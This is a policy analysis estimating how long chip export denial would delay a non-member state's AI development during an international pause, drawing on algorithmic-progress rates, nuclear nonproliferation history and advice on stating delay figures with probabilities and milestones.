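*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts models and tests on a single scale and estimates how much of the progress came from better methods. According to Epoch AI's summary, developers need about six times less training computing each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, an outsider that starts with 1 per cent of the computing it needs would have the equivalent of 6 per cent after one year, 36 per cent after two and 100 per cent after about 2.6, without buying more chips. Scher and colleagues use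 an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives 4.2 years.

Much higher rates are possible for a developer that is catching up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that had reached each level of capability with the least computing so far. Between 2023 and 2025, the computing required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A reader commenting on the paper objected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely drove this result, and expected a rate close to the earlier estimates without them. This objection is a good reason not to treat 60 as the normal rate, though an outsider might well be trying to match a wasteful model.

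| Yearly improvement in methods | Years to wait with a tenth of the computing | With a hundredth | With a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Each tenfold cut in an outsider's chips adds the same delay, so catching smugglers adds less delay than one might expect. In IFP's scenarios for 2026, China obtains about 2.7 times as many chips under a ban with smuggling as it would without. At a rate of sixfold per year, that much smuggling would save an outsider only about half a year.

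MIRI points out that chips break down with use, which would shrink the outsider's stock. But even if a fifth of the chips failed every year, the wait would lengthen only from 2.6 to 2.9 years at the sixfold rate and from 4.2 to 5.3 years at the threefold rate.

The outsider could also run its chips for longer. If a normal training run takes three months, a year-long run provides four times as many operations. At a threefold rate, the outsider could start the year-long run after 2.9 years and finish after 3.9. If it waited until a three-month run was enough, it would finish after about 4.4 years.

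A hundredfold shortage of computing power is realistic. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations in training. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ is at most a hundred times lower, so if training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a run within the limit could match those models in 2.6 years or less. The draft therefore has to ban research as well as large training runs. Without the research ban, even the 16-chip limit would weaken quickly. After four years of threefold annual improvement, 16 chips could train the equal of DeepSeek-V3 in about three months.

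*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring chips. A commenter replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need. That is true of those capabilities, but the disclosure still shortens the wait for a model comparable to existing ones.

### Whether the outsider gets the better methods

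The formula assumes that an outsider keeps receiving the improvements that researchers everywhere are making now. A pause would probably slow those improvements and keep some of them from the outsider.

Most of the people who make them would live in member countries, where the work would be illegal. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Some might move to a non-member country, as MIRI fears, but they would leave behind most of their colleagues and nearly all of their chips.

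The lost chips would slow their research. Kaplan believes that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress, but he also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These views are compatible because researchers find better methods by running experiments. A company may train a model with fairly few operations after using many more on experiments to learn how to do it. An outsider with just enough chips for the final run might therefore never discover the method that makes the run possible.

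*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes two ways a shortage of chips can hold up this work. Some innovations take many operations to develop because researchers have to train large models. Others, such as better ways of dividing work among chips, need few operations but many chips at once. An outsider with 500 chips can accumulate operations by running them for longer, but it can't test a way of coordinating 50,000 chips.

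Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt that allows a rough calculation:

software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Suppose an outsider has as many researchers as the leading companies but one hundredth of their research computing. Its progress would be about an eighth as fast. If the leaders' methods improved sixfold a year, the outsider's own would improve by a factor of only 1.25. A hundredfold improvement would then take it about twenty years, compared with 2.6 years if it kept receiving the leaders' methods. The twenty-year figure is unreliable because the exponents come from one researcher's model, which describes companies with far more chips. But the gap between the two figures shows that the length of the delay depends heavily on whether foreign methods keep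 arriving.

An outsider would lose the benefit of others' research gradually, because it would start with everything already published and could hire foreign researchers or steal unpublished methods. If those sources gave it one more year of sixfold improvement before it had to depend on its own work, it would need thirteen to fourteen years. MIRI similarly expects that a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage.

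Some methods also help less when a developer has few chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses estimates of how much efficiency developers gained by replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, on which today's language models are based. The estimated gain was 28-fold at 10¹⁷ operations, but about sixfold at 10¹⁵, one hundredth of the scale.

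These runs were tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for current models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect barely distorts leading companies' measurements of their own progress, because they probably measure it every few months. His argument applies less well to an outsider whose computing stays at one hundredth of theirs for years.

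Progress could also be much faster than sixfold a year by the time a pause begins. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent group found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Doubling the pace squares the yearly improvement, so sixfold would become 36-fold and the 2.6-year wait would fall to 1.3 years.

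Outsiders cannot check the finding closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli reports that METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself, but he puts the share below half after including the growth in Anthropic's research computing. Either explanation suggests that an outsider would struggle to keep up the same pace, since it would lack the best models, the chips to run them, or both.

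### Suppliers, starting points and secrecy

Chip supply is far more concentrated than the supply of most nuclear goods was. According to MIRI, American companies design most AI chips, TSMC makes almost all the processors, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. If all their governments joined, an outsider could buy only from smugglers, so past delay figures are probably too low in this respect. They would be a better guide if even one of those governments stayed out.

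Whether China joins also determines which past cases are comparable. If it stayed out of the pause, it would resemble the Soviet Union more than Pakistan or Libya, and its existing factories and chips would reduce the effect of new refusals. If it joined, most of the remaining outsiders would be more like the least industrial countries in the 1964 centrifuge study, which could not succeed without foreign help.

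Large training projects would be harder to hide from outsiders than Pakistan's centrifuges, which American analysts missed for years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes that most AI chips sit in giant data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If enforcers can see a project, they can work out which sellers to press, so denial should cause a longer delay than it did in Pakistan.

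This advantage shrinks as methods improve, and the research that improves them is hard to detect from the start. At the sixfold rate, a project that initially needs 100,000 chips would need about 2,800 two years later, and a building for 2,800 chips is much easier to disguise. MIRI's draft would let its technical body lower the limits quickly in response, but that helps only where inspectors can enter.

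Past programs also differed in how hard their governments tried, and India, Egypt and Pakistan all held back at times. None of them could hope to overtake the United States, but a pause would give an outsider the chance to own the most capable AI. MIRI warns that a state that thinks it can get there before others stop it may "dash for the finish line".

A figure from a half-hearted nuclear program is likely to overstate how long denial would delay a determined AI program, though extra effort would help only up to a point. If the outsider put four times as many of its chips into one project, it would save about nine months at the sixfold rate and fifteen at the threefold rate. Hymans's account of leaders who wreck projects by interfering suggests that determination could even slow the project. The threat of sanctions or attack might also make the outsider's government more cautious.

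### Longer or shorter delays than in nuclear history

The best official estimate for Pakistan's enrichment program was a delay of about two years, and the 1964 study expected secrecy to delay capable countries by two or three years. There are good reasons to expect a longer delay from a pause. The British and West German governments that the United States lobbied in the 1970s had exports to protect and did not think a Pakistani bomb threatened their survival. Members of a pause would presumably have joined because they feared what would happen if it failed, so they should be more willing to enforce export refusals.

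An outsider would also have fewer alternatives. A country that could not buy a reprocessing plant could enrich uranium instead, as Pakistan did, but there is no established way to train a leading AI model without large numbers of advanced chips. If denial also slowed the outsider's research, each method it had to discover for itself would add to the delay.

A single discovery could undo much of this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold rate. They warn that another such jump might come with little notice, and that an approach other than deep learning, the basis of current systems, might need far less computing. Nuclear suppliers did not face a similar risk that a new idea would sharply reduce the uranium needed for a bomb.

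Theft is also a greater danger, because a trained model is a set of files. An outsider that copied them would reach the milestone without training anything, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still has to make the uranium or plutonium. According to MIRI, a state without many chips could not run such a model at a competitive cost, so a thief would gain less than the members had. It might still gain enough to speed up its own research.

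The argument for longer delays seems stronger for a small outsider facing an American and Chinese coalition, because it would lose most of its sources of chips and methods at once. If only the United States paused, the argument for shorter delays would be much stronger for China. Scher and colleagues expect China to catch up in about six months if supply continues, and it already owns enough chips to train models close to the best American ones. New refusals to supply it would probably add little to those six months, though they could slow whatever it tried to build next.

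### How to state a delay figure

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger even if it gained only "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, provided developers used that time to make their models safer. A planner who accepts this needs to know whether denial would gain one year or three, but most of the historical evidence is not precise enough to show which.

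An estimate of the delay first needs a milestone that someone can check, such as "matches the best model released by December 2026 on a named set of private tests." "Catches up with the frontier" is too vague. Planners who care about a more dangerous capability should estimate its date separately, because the evidence for it will be weaker.

The delay from denial is how much longer an outsider takes without new chips than it would if it could buy them freely while the pause is in force. A comparison with a world that has no pause would also include the effect of the members' own restraint, because the outsider could then go on learning from new American models.

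Suppose an outsider with full supply would catch up in two years, as Scher and colleagues roughly estimate for the next closest developer after China. Suppose also that when suppliers begin refusing to sell to it, the outsider has one hundredth of the computing power it needs.

| Improvement in the outsider's methods | Catches up after (years) | Delay from denial (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold every year | 2.6 | 0.6 |
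| Threefold every year | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Sixfold for one year, then 1.25-fold | 13.5 | 11.5 |

Averaging the last column would hide why the figures differ. The planner would do better to report that denial adds a delay of between about seven months and a little over two years if better methods keep reaching the outsider, and perhaps more than ten years if those methods stop reaching it. Governments could also use the difference between the two cases to see how much more delay they would gain by restricting research as well as chips.

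Each range should come with a probability and the conditions under which it applies. The estimate of secret Chinese computing that a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A* is a good model. It gives an 80 per cent chance that a competent effort to divert chips, starting a year before the agreement, would obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing. It assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and finds no unambiguous evidence of cheating. The fourteenfold gap between those figures alone makes a difference of about 1.5 years at the sixfold rate or 2.4 at the threefold rate. The planner should also say whether a date is the earliest possible or the most likely, because most of the countries on the American list of 1975 never met their earliest dates.

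Finally, the planner should name in advance the evidence that would change the figure. The most useful evidence would be a yearly measurement of the computing needed to reach a fixed score. If the best model at the start took 10²⁶ operations to train, a model with the same score should need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later at the sixfold rate, 3.3 × 10²⁵ at the threefold rate and 8 × 10²⁵ at the 1.25-fold rate. Companies could supply these figures from their records before a pause, and Davidson has already asked them to publish more data on how they measure algorithmic progress. During a pause, inspectors could track the best score that anyone achieves with a permitted training run of 10²⁴ operations.

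News about the outsider should also change the estimate. A hidden data centre, a working chip factory or the arrival of a few dozen experienced researchers should each shorten it, while repeated failures to reproduce known methods should lengthen it. The estimate should also be dated, because an outsider that was 2.6 years from its milestone when the pause began would be 1.6 years away a year later, even if the coalition had stopped every chip.
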